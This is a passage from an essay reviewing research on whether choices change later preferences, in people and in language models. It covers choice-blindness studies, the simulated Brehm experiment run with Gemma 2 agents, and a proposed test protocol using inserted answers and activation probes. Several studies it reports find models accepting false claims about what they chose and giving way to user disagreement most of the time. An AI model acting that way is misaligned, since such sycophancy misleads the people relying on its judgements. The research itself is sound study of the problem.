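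Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, avoided copying by asking a different question the second time. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn as its answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked, for example, whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of each conversation differed by a single token. Because Armstrong supplied both versions of the first answer, neither could reveal the model's preference, so there was no selection artifact. In 22 open-weight models, the first answer shifted the second, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in the opposite.

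Armstrong traced most of this shift to a single pattern in each model's internal activity that was shared across topics. Removing the pattern left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random one left most of it. The models therefore seem to register an earlier answer in a similar way whatever the topic. But in the main version of the experiment, Armstrong prompted the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Someone who calls chess a sport is probably more likely to call it physically demanding, so the model could be sensibly inferring that person's views from the first answer, much as Bem thought people infer their own.

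### Telling a model that it chose the other option

Wu tested for choice blindness, as in the experiment with secretly switched jams. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses, said which was better and explained why. In the next message, Wu congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. A control version used the same wording but named the response the model had picked.

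Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Most models thus detected the mistake, but it was easy to detect because their real choice and their reasons for it were still in the context. The student would be in a similar position if someone told her that she had taken the lamp while she was holding the toaster and her written reasons for wanting it.

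Wu then repeated the test with a first answer that gave the model's choice without reasons. Four models accepted the false statement significantly more often, and in DeepSeek-R1 the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model accepted it less often, and six still detected the error nearly every time. Wu concludes that some models detect it by comparing the new message with their earlier text, while others go back to the two responses. However, the first answer still contained the letter of the real choice, so DeepSeek-R1 may have recognised the contradiction and gone along with the user anyway.

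Models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their first preference was weak. Wu counted a preference as weak if it differed from the pair's original human label. This is a crude measure, because a model can disagree with a label and still have a strong preference. Wu's own human participants agreed with these labels only 56.1% of the time.

In another version, Wu openly objected to the model's choice, correctly stating which response it had preferred but saying that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Like GPT-4o in the latitude experiment, these models kept a choice until someone disagreed with it.

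A model can accept a false choice without coming to prefer it. The user's false statement was still in the conversation when the model gave its new reasons, and Wu did not ask for separate ratings of the two responses afterwards. The model may have praised response A only because it was asked what made A better.

Wu also tested 50 people with the same kind of material. Each person chose the better response in 20 pairs, and in four of these trials the next page showed the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed 9.0% of the swaps. They had to rely on memory because the page no longer showed the response they had chosen, so the result does not show that people are worse than models at the same task.

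People who fail to report a swap also have not necessarily adopted the other choice. In 34.5% of the trials, people reported nothing wrong but gave reasons that fit their original choice. Only 21.0% of the explanations clearly drew on the response that had replaced it. Most of the rest were too vague to show which response the person was explaining.

### False choices that changed people's later preferences

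In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) continued to study people after the swap. They showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs, the person also had to explain the choice while holding the photograph. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected.

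People noticed 11% of the swaps immediately and another 9% when they saw the face they had chosen. After the experiment, they claimed to have noticed a further 13%. About two thirds went undetected.

After explaining each choice, people rated both faces from 1 to 10. They later chose between all the pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own. In the table, "chosen" means the face the person originally pointed to. The averages include trials in which people detected the swap.

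| When people rated the faces | Chosen face | Rejected face | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the choice, no swap | 5.8 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| Just after the choice, swap | 5.1 | 5.5 | −0.35 |
| At the end, no swap | 5.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| At the end, swap | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.2 |

Some gaps differ slightly from the averages because of rounding. Nobody rated the faces before choosing, so these figures do not measure spread, but the pairs without a swap show how people would otherwise have rated the faces. By the end, the swap had narrowed the gap mainly by raising the rating of the face that people had first rejected and then believed they had chosen. The small fall in the other face's rating could be due to chance. The separate ratings show which face accounts for most of the change, unlike the confidence scores in the latitude experiment.

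The later choices changed as well. People picked the same face again in 93.3% of the pairs without a swap but in only 56.6% of those with one. After undetected swaps, they did so in 43.8% of pairs, so more than half the time they chose the face they had originally turned down.

The selection artifact would have worked against these results, as in any choice-blindness experiment. Johansson and colleagues also regrouped the data by whether people believed they had chosen the left or right face. This was effectively random because the experimenter swapped half of the pairs. The groups' final ratings differed by 0.73 standard deviations, well above the 0.2 to 0.4 that other controlled experiments suggest. However, the analysis treated 240 trials by 40 people as independent, so the estimate is less certain than it appears.

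People may also have come to like the rejected face because they looked at it longer. In a second experiment, 20 people held some of the faces they had turned down for ten seconds, knowing that these were not their choices. They picked their original face again 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% among 20 others whose undisguised choice was followed by a secret swap. The difference only just reached significance (p < .05). Looking longer may still account for part of the change, since people who held the face they preferred picked it again 88.3% of the time.

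The swaps altered what people believed they had chosen without changing their actual choice. Johansson and colleagues therefore think the belief drives the change in preference, and they favour self-perception over dissonance as the explanation. They cite measurements showing that people's pupils widened after detected swaps but not after undetected ones, which suggests that people felt no surprise or conflict when they missed a swap. But Wu cites more recent pupil measurements suggesting that some people register a swap without reporting it, so people in these experiments may have felt some discomfort.

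## 2026: Brehm's experiment run with language-model agents

Matyas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, appear to be the only researchers so far who have run the full rate-choose-rate sequence of Brehm's experiment on a language model. Lehr and colleagues had asked whether GPT-4o shows something like dissonance by itself. Matyas and colleagues wanted to turn the theories of Festinger, Aronson and Bem into working programs to learn what assumptions each theory needs to produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

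### The simulated participants

The researchers used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small open-weight model that Google released in 2024. They ran it in Concordia, a software library for simulations that resemble the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. The model reads a character's memories and recent events, then writes what the character does next. A program called the Game Master determines what happens as a result. Each step represents two minutes for the character.

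Each character had a random personality profile, along with childhood and adult memories that the model had written to fit the profile. Characters also remembered how they had heard about the study, and they spent the hour before the study somewhere that suited them, such as a library or a café.

At the laboratory, an experimenter showed the character three products picked at random from a list of ten that included an air fryer, wireless earbuds, a desk lamp and a framed art print. The character rated each from 1 to 8 and could then take home one of two. The ratings of those two were no more than one point apart in a close choice and at least three points apart in an easy one. The character had three steps to think it over. The experimenter then packed up the chosen product, put the others away and asked for new ratings of all three.

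### What happens between the choice and the second rating

The researchers ran four kinds of agent. In the plain one, Gemma 2 plays the character without reasoning steps taken from a theory. The other three answer a fixed series of questions before each action, and each answer is added to the context for the next question. The Festinger agent works as follows.

1. The model summarises the character's situation.
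2. It names three things the character probably has attitudes about, and uses relevant memories to write down an attitude to each.
3. It names three people, objects or tasks that the character is dealing with, and writes down something the character knows about each.
4. It checks whether any of these cognitions conflict, using Festinger's definition of inconsistency.
5. If they do, the program adds a sentence stating that the conflict is causing the character psychological discomfort. The model then suggests three ways to resolve it.
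6. The model picks the most helpful one. The prompt reminds it that people tend to rationalise their past actions rather than admit they were wrong.
7. The model rewrites this resolution as a new belief, attitude or plan, and the program stores it in the character's memory as a thought.

In an invented example, a character who chose the art print over a blender might then think that the print will brighten her kitchen every morning. That thought is in the model's context when it generates her second rating of the print.

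The Aronson agent first works out the standards by which the character judges herself. It then looks only for conflicts with those standards, such as signs that she has acted irrationally, incompetently or immorally. It resolves any conflict it finds as the Festinger agent does, with the same reminder about rationalising.

In the Bem agent, the model reads the character's 25 most recent memories and describes what her actions show about the kind of person she is. It then describes the kind of situation she is in and what a person like her would do in it. The agent does not look for conflicts, and none of these prompts includes an instruction to justify the choice.

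### The ratings

Matyas and colleagues ran each agent 50 times with each kind of choice. The table gives the average change in ratings, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Participants | Close choice | Easy choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festinger agent | 1.18 (0.24) | 0.15 (0.10) | 1.03 (0.26) |
| Aronson agent | 1.55 (0.21) | 0.29 (0.13) | 1.26 (0.25) |
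| Bem agent | 1.45 (0.25) | −0.50 (0.16) | 1.95 (0.30) |
| Plain model | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.02 (0.12) | 0.18 (0.18) |
| Brehm's students | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

All three theory-based agents changed their ratings much more after close choices than after easy ones, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. The plain model's ratings hardly changed. Its result after close choices is compatible with both no change and a rise of almost half a point.

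The results do little to distinguish the theories. After close choices, the differences between the three agents could easily be due to chance. After easy choices, only the Bem agent stands out, with an average clearly below zero. Self-perception theory does not predict this, since a person who infers her tastes from her choice should like the chosen product at least as much as before.

### What the comparison with Brehm measures

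In the caption to their results, Matyas and colleagues call these figures changes in the rating of the chosen item. But when describing their method, they say the main measure covers both products on offer, which would make it the spread.

In Brehm's paper, the two comparison figures are spreads for the students who read reports about other products, before his correction for the drift of extreme ratings. After close choices, the chosen product's rating rose by 0.20 and the rejected one's fell by 0.66, a spread of 0.86. After easy choices, the ratings rose by 0.33 and fell by 0.14, a spread of 0.47.

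If the agents' figures are also spreads, they can be compared directly with Brehm's, and the agents changed more than his students after close choices and less after easy ones. If the figures cover only the chosen product, the comparison is different. Brehm's students raised their ratings of the chosen product by 0.20 after a close choice and 0.33 after an easy one, so the theory-based agents would not reproduce his result. The plain model would match his figure for close choices exactly.

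The maximum rating is 8, so the chosen product's rating can rise by 1.55 on average only if its first rating averaged 6.45 or less. In the one full example from this experiment that Matyas and colleagues print, both options start at 7. This makes it slightly more likely that the figures are spreads, but one example is not enough to be sure. In either case, the table does not show whether the agents came to rate the chosen product higher, the rejected one lower, or both.

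The target was also weak, because the difference between close and easy choices in this pair of groups could have been due to chance, and the selection artifact alone would produce a difference in the same direction.

### Adjusting the experiment until it worked

The agents did not behave like this at first. Matyas and colleagues report testing the three theory-based agents repeatedly until these reproduced the known effects, and describe the changes this required.

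The software originally could not use a character's ratings to decide which products to offer. The researchers therefore picked some products they expected everyone to want, such as wireless headphones, and others they expected nobody to want, such as a wooden spoon or a toy horse. Characters often took the unwanted ones. They distrusted consumer technology, worried about surveillance or criticised capitalism, and in many cases the expected change in ratings disappeared. To prevent this, the researchers had the experimenter explain at every rating that desirability meant "net usefulness", the same definition Brehm had given his students.

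Brehm's cover story also caused a problem. When the experimenter presented the study as contract work for manufacturers, characters became suspicious of him and the companies. The researchers then gave every character a memory stating that she had no ethical concerns and found the experimenter genuine and trustworthy. Brehm, by contrast, had to win his students' trust through what he told them and could not be sure he had succeeded.

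Matyas and colleagues also simulated two other classic experiments, which needed similar changes. In one, participants turn pegs on a board for half an hour, a task meant to be boring. Some characters treated it as meditation or a test of concentration, so the researchers wrote into their memories that they found it tedious. In the other, participants expect to have to eat a worm, and some characters objected on grounds of animal welfare or research ethics.

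Matyas and colleagues regard this work as part of the method, not just debugging. A theory stated in words leaves many details open, and a program cannot run until someone fills them in. They argue that each failure exposed something the psychologists of the 1950s had taken for granted, such as that participants would trust a man in a lab coat and see a toaster as just a useful object. They write that if an agent fails to show the effect, the theory may still be right, because the situation may not have triggered the process it describes. They present the simulations as a way to find which conditions trigger that process, which researchers could then test with people.

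This is a reasonable way to develop hypotheses. Researchers could test, for example, whether people who distrust the company behind a study show less spread. But the characters' suspicion of manufacturers may reflect Gemma 2 more than it reflects people today, and only experiments with people can show whether it does.

The method is much less useful as a test of the theories. Researchers who change the situation whenever an agent fails, and stop when it succeeds, are likely to end up with a success whether or not the theory is true. The 50 runs show how consistently the final version produces the pattern, but not how many other reasonable versions would have produced it. Matyas and colleagues accept that other ways of programming the theories might give different numbers, and that someone still needs to test the effect of rewording the prompts or removing individual steps. They claim only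 that the mechanisms are sufficient to produce the effects, and do not present the numbers as estimates of effects in people.

### The self-affirmation test

The researchers also simulated Steele's finding that people change their ratings less after affirming a value that matters to them. Before rating the products, the character spent six simulated minutes writing about an important personal value.

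At first this had the opposite effect, and the agents changed their attitudes more. Matyas and colleagues suggest that writing about their values made the agents more alert to anything in the study that conflicted with those values. In 1997, Blanton and colleagues had found something similar in people when an affirmation reminded them of a standard they then violated. The definition of desirability and the assurances about the experimenter helped remove such conflicts. After these changes, all three theory-based agents changed their ratings less if they had written about a value, while the plain model was largely unaffected.

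The Festinger and Bem agents showed this reduction only when the value the character wrote about fitted the task. For the reported runs of the product experiment, the researchers therefore fixed the values as respect for authority and helpfulness, although characters could in principle pick from a list that included humour, creativity and athletic ability. Steele's theory does not require such a fit, so the two agents' behaviour only partly supports it. Matyas and colleagues reply that results with people also vary, and that some people may happen to think of values that justify what they are about to do.

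The Aronson agent showed the reduction regardless of the value, but its prompts more or less guarantee this. When the agent finds a conflict, it searches the past hour for a moment when the character reflected on an unrelated value. If it finds one, it checks whether the conflict still threatens her view of herself. If not, the next prompt states that she feels no pressure to rationalise and calls for a thought that reaffirms her existing attitudes. This step is closer to Steele's theory than to Aronson's.

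In the printed example, a character called Sandra writes about spontaneity, rates a blender and an art print 7 each, and takes the print. In the model's output, this choice conflicts with her idea of herself as rational, but the conflict is trivial compared with what she has just affirmed. She then appreciates the beauty of the print and still values the practicality of the blender. The example shows clearly how the agent works, but the program is following an instruction not to rationalise, so its behaviour is weak evidence about why people stop rationalising.

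### Did choosing change the ratings?

The theory-based agents changed their ratings after close choices, but several things besides the choice could have contributed.

The simulation cannot measure Chen and Risen's selection artifact because it has no rate-rate-choose control. A simulated character's "true liking" can mean the average rating the model would give if it answered many times from the same memories, and a single first rating may differ from that average.

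The formula for two options with equal first ratings gives a rough estimate of how large the artifact could be. If the figures in the table are spreads and characters always choose what they like more, true liking would have to vary by about 1.0 to 1.4 points (one standard deviation) among products with the same first rating for fixed preferences to produce spreads of 1.18 to 1.55. That is a lot of variation for an 8-point scale, especially since the first ratings remain in the character's memory and the model can repeat them. The artifact therefore probably does not explain the whole change, but it could explain a good part of it.

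Noisy ratings might also explain the Bem agent's odd result. Even when preferences are fixed, noise in the ratings can produce a positive spread after close choices and a negative spread after easy ones.

The plain model went through the same procedure and showed little change, which suggests the artifact was small for that agent. It may have been larger for the other agents because they generate several extra passages of text before each rating, and random differences in those passages could make their first ratings less precise.

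The wording of the close choice is also a problem. The researchers added a sentence only in that condition, saying that the character was deliberating over a dilemma, having rated the two products about equally. Four entries in Sandra's memory mention how similar her ratings were, and the one that records her choice says that she took the print "despite" those ratings. Picking one of two equally liked products is not irrational, but the word "despite" implies that it is, and the model's output then described a conflict with her rationality. Brehm's students had to notice for themselves that a choice was difficult. The larger change after close choices could therefore come partly from the text describing them.

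The Festinger and Aronson agents are also instructed to produce much of the result. Once the model has reported a conflict, it is instructed to propose a change that would resolve it and is reminded that people rationalise what they have done. A different reminder, for example that people often regret a choice at first, might have led to different ratings. The discomfort in these agents is a sentence that the program inserts, so their behaviour cannot show whether discomfort is necessary. The Bem agent has no such instructions and still changed its ratings by 1.45 points after close choices. This makes it the most interesting of the three, although the concerns about the artifact and the wording of the choice apply to it as well.

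Some of the change may also have come before the choice. The agents go through their questions at every step, including the three steps in which the character thinks about the two products. For example, Sandra stares at the landscape in the art print before she takes it. Text like this could both raise the print's second rating and make her more likely to choose it. Lee and Daunizeau similarly propose that people revise their opinions while deliberating.

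The simulation shows that a record of a choice, together with suitable prompts, can lead a small language model to rate products differently. This finding is about the whole program, so it does not show that choosing has this effect on Gemma 2 without the prompts. There is little sign of the effect in the plain model.

### The plain model and other tests

Matyas and colleagues write that the plain model produced no attitude change in any of their experiments, and conclude that the changes in the other agents come from the structure they built around the model. Their results for the peg-turning task do not quite fit this. After the task, some characters were paid $5 or $200 to tell another participant that it had been enjoyable, while a control group described how they had found it. On a scale from −5 to 5, the plain model rated the task 1.15 after the small payment and 1.33 after the large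 one, compared with 0.40 in the control group.

Dissonance theory predicts a higher rating after the small payment, because $5 is little justification for lying, but the plain model did not show this. It did rate the task more favourably after praising it, by about four standard errors or more in both cases. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted similarly towards the essays in its context. This is induced compliance rather than a choice between products, but it suggests that Gemma 2's evaluations can follow what it said earlier without a theory to guide them.

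Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that other language models often judge an answer or action more favourably when it appears to be their own. The plain model's small change after choosing a product is therefore a poor guide to how newer and larger models would behave in Brehm's experiment.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) is the study closest to that experiment. Models rate how gains and losses would feel and also choose between options. In one condition, a model chooses with its own earlier ratings in the context, which tests whether ratings influence later choices rather than whether choices influence later ratings.

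It did find, however, that models rated gains and losses asymmetrically only when they could not compare each amount with others. A model's rating thus depends partly on what else is in its context. In the rate-choose-rate order, the context for the second rating includes a direct comparison of the two products that was absent for the first. That comparison might move the ratings apart even if the model were never asked to choose.

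## What a valid test on a language model requires

Matyas and colleagues' simulation had no control order, described close choices in different words from easy ones, and reported one figure for two products. A stronger test can avoid these problems because a researcher can restart a model from the same text as often as needed and change one line at a time.

1. Ask the model to rate each product many times, each time in a fresh context, and average the ratings.
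2. Put products with similar averages into pairs, and present every pair in both orders.
3. Pick one product of the pair at random and write it into the conversation as the model's answer.
4. Ask for new ratings with that answer visible, hidden or attributed to another model. Rate the two products in separate copies of the conversation, so that neither rating can influence the other.
5. In further runs, let the model choose for itself, either before the second rating or after it (the rate-rate-choose order).
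6. Report the changes for chosen and rejected products separately as well as the spread.

### How many first ratings

The selection artifact depends on how much true liking can differ between two products with the same first rating. A model's true liking for a product is the average rating it would give over endless repetitions. Suppose true liking has a variance of 1 across products, each rating adds random error with a variance of 1, and the model always chooses the product with the higher true liking. Among products with the same rating, true liking then has a variance of (1 × 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The formula for equally rated options gives a spread of 2√(0.5/π), or about 0.80 points, even though no preference has changed.

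Averaging n independent ratings reduces the error variance to 1/n and the remaining variance in liking to 1/(n + 1), so

expected false spread = 2 / √(π(n + 1))

| First ratings averaged | Expected false spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

With one rating per product, the artifact would be much larger than a real effect of 0.3 points, but with 100 ratings, most of the measured effect would be real. Each rating has to come from a fresh context because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it.

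Repeated sampling is useful only if a model's answers have a stable average. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers settled quickly, and the patterns held when the researchers changed the temperature, the prompt or the order. But the models agreed little with one another, so a result from one model is weak evidence about the others.

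Averaging does not remove errors that come from how the question is asked. A model may choose one gamble over another but, in a separate conversation, put a higher price on the gamble it turned down. Psychologists have documented this pattern, called preference reversal, in people since the 1970s. Rating a toaster on its own may likewise involve different considerations from comparing it with a lamp. If the second rating follows a comparison, it may agree better with the choice than the first one did, even if choosing had no effect. Suppose that rating products in isolation adds a component with a variance of only 0.1, which disappears once the model has compared them. That would leave a false spread of about 0.34, however many first ratings the researcher averaged. This is the main reason for also assigning the choice at random.

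### Temperature zero and coarse scales

At temperature zero, a hundred fresh ratings are normally identical, so averaging them doesn't help. The ratings have no random error, but they still have rounding error. Suppose the toaster is worth 6.4 to the model and the lamp 5.6, and the model answers with the nearest whole number. It rates both 6. If the later conversation raises both values by 0.2, the toaster gets a 7 and the lamp stays at 6. If it lowers both by 0.2, the toaster stays at 6 and the lamp drops to 5. The spread is 1 in both cases, although the gap between the underlying values never changed.

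Rounding error doesn't average out over many pairs. If products rated 6 have true values spread evenly between 5.5 and 6.5, the model chooses the product with the higher true value in each pair, and the conversation raises all the values by 0.2, the chosen product will get a 7 in 36% of pairs and the rejected one in 4%. The average false spread is 0.32. Rounding can also hide a real change, since a product that rises from 6.0 to 6.3 still gets a 6.

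A scale from 0 to 100 reduces the rounding, but models also prefer some numbers to others. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, and all five favoured the larger one, in 70% to 79% of comparisons. This preference would affect every condition of an experiment in much the same way, so it would mostly cancel out when conditions are compared, but it makes a single rating of 87 hard to interpret.

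It is better to keep the short scale and calculate the probability-weighted rating at temperature 1. With an open-weight model, one pass gives the probability of every answer, so the researcher can calculate the rating for that wording exactly, without sampling. Companies often do not reveal these probabilities for their own models, in which case the researcher has to estimate the rating from repeated samples.

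Temperature zero also makes the model choose the same product every time it gets the same prompt. The researcher then can't see how the model would rate the products after choosing the other one, unless someone writes that choice into the prompt.

### Close pairs in both orders

The test needs pairs of dissimilar products that the model rates about equally, because dissonance theory predicts the most spread for these close choices. It also needs easy choices for comparison, presented with exactly the same wording. However, models are most sensitive to the order of the options when the choice is close.

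Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had seven open-weight models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. They showed every pair in both orders and counted how often position rather than content decided the choice, meaning that the model picked the same position both times.

| Type of pair | Choices decided by position |
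|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | 0% |
| Higher return comes with higher risk | 14% |
| Both have equal utility, according to a fitted model | 42% |

There were 1,260 pairs of each type. In the last row, the figures for individual models ranged from 27% to 59%. A researcher who tested for position effects only with obvious choices would find none and might wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter.

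The direction of the position effect also varies. In Blumer and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two baby names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini picked the first of two fictional cities 39% of the time. Asking for reasoning does not solve the problem. When Buchanan and Foster had four models explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position effect grew in three and changed direction in the fourth.

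Presenting both orders lets the researcher separate the model's preference from the effect of position. If the first-listed product's logit is 1.4 higher than the second's when the toaster comes first, and 0.6 higher when the lamp does, then the model's preference for the toaster is half the difference, (1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4, and the advantage of being listed first is half the sum, (1.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.0. At temperature 1, this model would choose the toaster 80% of the time when it came first and 35% of the time when it came second. At temperature zero, it would choose whichever product came first.

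The menu should contain only the two products. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third portfolio, clearly worse than the other two, changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

The researcher should also vary the wording and treat the pair, not the run, as the unit of analysis. Blumer and colleagues used 50 versions of their question because small changes in phrasing shifted the models' preferences. They compared each pair up to 100 times but counted it only once in their significance tests. A thousand runs with one pair give a precise estimate for that pair but almost no information about others. If the true spread varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the researcher needs about 196 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average spread of 0.2 points.

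### Assigning the choice at random

Even with 100 first ratings and both orders, some artifact remains as long as the model's own preferences determine which product counts as chosen. To make the choice independent of those preferences, the researcher can toss a coin for each run and write "Toaster" or "Lamp" into the conversation as the model's answer. Armstrong did this with yes-or-no answers.

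Since every pair appears with both answers, the researcher can compare each product with itself:

spread = ½ × [(toaster when chosen − toaster when rejected) + (lamp when chosen − lamp when rejected)]

Averaging the spread over the two answers cancels the first ratings, so they do not appear in this formula and errors in them cannot create a false spread. The first ratings are still useful for finding close pairs and for checking whether an inserted choice goes against the model's usual preference.

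To report the two products separately, the researcher needs a baseline in which the model compares them without choosing. The following ratings are invented.

| Conversation | Toaster | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| "Toaster" inserted as the answer | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| "Lamp" inserted as the answer | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Products compared, no choice | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The spread is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. Relative to the baseline, each product's rating rises by 0.2 when it is chosen and falls by 0.5 when it is rejected, so most of the spread comes from rejection. The original fresh-context ratings would be a worse baseline because reading about a competing product may change a rating whether or not a choice follows.

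### When the inserted answer looks foreign

One drawback of inserting answers is that a model may not treat them as its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with everyday questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model gave the same answer in all seven phrasings, then inserted text arguing for one side or the other. When asked whether the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified 9% to 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on where they were placed. It never misidentified its own text as inserted.

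Models also returned to their usual preference without flagging anything. In a version of the experiment close to the protocol described here, the researchers fabricated an earlier answer and then asked for a final one. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 reverted to its own preference even though it accepted the fabricated answer as its own when asked. Rewriting inserted reasoning in another model's style made the Anthropic models much more likely to detect it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. But all eight models were much more likely to resist text that opposed their preference than text that agreed with it.

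Text that a model did not write can change its probabilities even if nobody asks about that text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that five chat models were each more certain of the next token when continuing their own answers than when continuing those of other models. The models also tended to settle on a topic before writing the first word, and forcing them to begin with another topic made them less certain of the tokens that followed. Inserting a choice that a model was unlikely to make might therefore spread its probability over more ratings. Near the top of a scale, that would lower the average rating even if the model's evaluation of the product had not changed.

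These problems should be smaller for close pairs. Wang and colleagues deliberately used stable preferences and inserted whole sentences. A spread experiment can instead use one-word answers and pairs for which both answers are plausible. An inserted "Toaster" is the same text as one the model sampled, so if no reasoning precedes it, the model cannot tell them apart. The researcher should therefore turn reasoning off for the choice and exclude pairs in which either answer has a probability below, say, 20%.

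It would also help to report results separately for inserted choices that agree with the model's usual preference and those that oppose it. If only the choices that agree raise ratings, the model may be rejecting the others, and the average would understate the effect. The researcher can ask the model whether it wrote the answer, but only after the ratings and in a separate copy of the conversation. Wang and colleagues found that warning models about insertions also made them more suspicious of genuine text.

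Position effects let a researcher randomise a model's own choice without inserting an answer it did not write. If a model picks whichever product comes first, randomising the order randomises its choice, regardless of how much it likes each product. Being listed first might raise a product's rating directly, so the researcher would have to measure the effect of order in conversations without a choice and subtract it. If this method and inserted answers gave similar results, the presence of text the model did not write would be an unlikely explanation for either.

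### Visible, hidden and attributed choices

Kumaran and colleagues masked answers with "xx", which may itself have lowered the model's confidence. A better test would hide the answer in two ways, by masking it in one version and leaving out the whole exchange in another. If ratings differ between the two versions, the mask has an effect of its own.

For the attributed version, the researcher keeps the sentence that names the product and changes only who is said to have chosen it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* describes the other model in its corresponding test as similar in size, which helps make the two sources comparable. A further version should attribute the choice to a coin toss, which carries no information about either product.

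Another control tests whether merely naming a product raises its rating. The researcher asks which of the two products should go back to the shop and inserts "Toaster" as the model's answer. If the toaster's rating rises as much as it did when the model was choosing a product to keep, being named is enough to raise it. Nakamura and Kawabata used similar logic when they asked people to pick the face they did not prefer.

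The work is manageable. Each pair needs six conversations: two with inserted answers, two with attributed answers and two hidden versions. With 200 pairs, two orders and a separate rating for each of the two products, that is 4,800 ratings per wording, not counting the coin toss and the other controls.

The runs with the model's own choices are still necessary, because the theories are about those choices. In both groups, the model first compares the products. In one group it then chooses before rating them, and in the other it rates them before choosing. As in the human experiments, the difference between the groups estimates the effect of choosing. Without the initial comparison in both groups, the model would have more opportunity to weigh up the products before rating them in the group that chooses first, which was Selinger and Tapp's objection to the human experiments.

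A model allows a check on this subtraction that is impossible with people. If the model's parameters are fixed, deleting its earlier choice from the conversation should produce the same spread as asking for the choice last. If the two results differ by more than chance, something other than the visible text is carrying information, such as a memory feature left on by mistake.

### Ratings, probabilities and activations

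Stated ratings are available for every model and are closest to what Brehm measured, but a single rating is coarse. The most common of several answers is not much better. If a model's probability of answering 7 instead of 6 rises from 30% to 45%, its average rating rises from 6.30 to 6.45, but its most common answer is still 6.

Token probabilities reveal such shifts and, unlike Kumaran and colleagues' confidence scores, give each product its own rating. However, they may not match what a model reports about itself. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models to rate health claims on a seven-point scale and to state their confidence. In Qwen3.5-9B, stated confidence differed substantially from how concentrated the probabilities were on one answer, while in Llama 3.3 70B the two were close. Asking a model how strongly it prefers the toaster could therefore give a different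 result from reading the probabilities.

Both measures depend on what the model is about to write. A model might give the toaster a higher rating because high ratings fit a conversation in which someone has chosen it, even if the model's internal representation of the toaster hasn't changed. Researchers can investigate this by examining activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

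In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 122B choose between thousands of pairs of tasks, and calculated a score for each task from these choices. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the scores. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. A similar probe trained on a separate program that only encodes the meaning of text predicted the scores less accurately.

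The probe also followed changes in preference. It scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones when Gemma had its ordinary assistant persona, and higher when the prompt gave it an evil persona. The probe trained on the separate program did not show this reversal, so the task description alone did not explain the change. The researchers then added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations on the text of one task and subtracted it from those on the other. This moved Gemma's probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect. The methods they tried in Qwen produced no comparable shift.

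In a spread experiment, a researcher would train such a probe on products and read it while the model processes each product's description for the second time. If an inserted choice raised the probe's score for the chosen product or lowered it for the rejected one, the choice would have affected the model's internal activations, not just the rating it prints. The result would still not explain why the change occurred. Gilg and colleagues' probe also responded to prompts such as "you adore cheese", so it might respond to an inserted choice because the choice describes the character the model is playing. The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, which suggests that it detects something broader than liking.

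A probe score can also change without influencing the answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the directions that best read a concept from activations can be weak at changing behaviour. The researcher should therefore cancel the shift in the score and see whether the spread disappears. If it does, the internal change probably helps cause the new ratings. If it remains, the probe may have picked out the wrong direction. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that tracked preferences about equally well.

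Altering activations can also make a model more decisive without changing what it prefers. In *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026), which examined phrases such as "men and women", steering mainly changed how strongly a model favoured the order it already preferred. A visible choice might similarly widen an existing gap between a model's ratings of two products. Random assignment guards against this too, because if the model already prefers the toaster, greater decisiveness would favour the toaster whichever answer the researcher inserted, and the effect would cancel out of the average.

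An intervention can change a model's preference without showing where the preference came from. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes interventions that change which number a model picks when any number would do, but does not establish how training produced the model's usual favourites. It defines preference as how a model distributes probability among valid answers in a given context. By that definition, any text that shifts the probabilities changes a preference, so a spread experiment has to establish which aspect of a recorded choice shifts them.

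### What each result would mean

The explanations predict different patterns across the conditions.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
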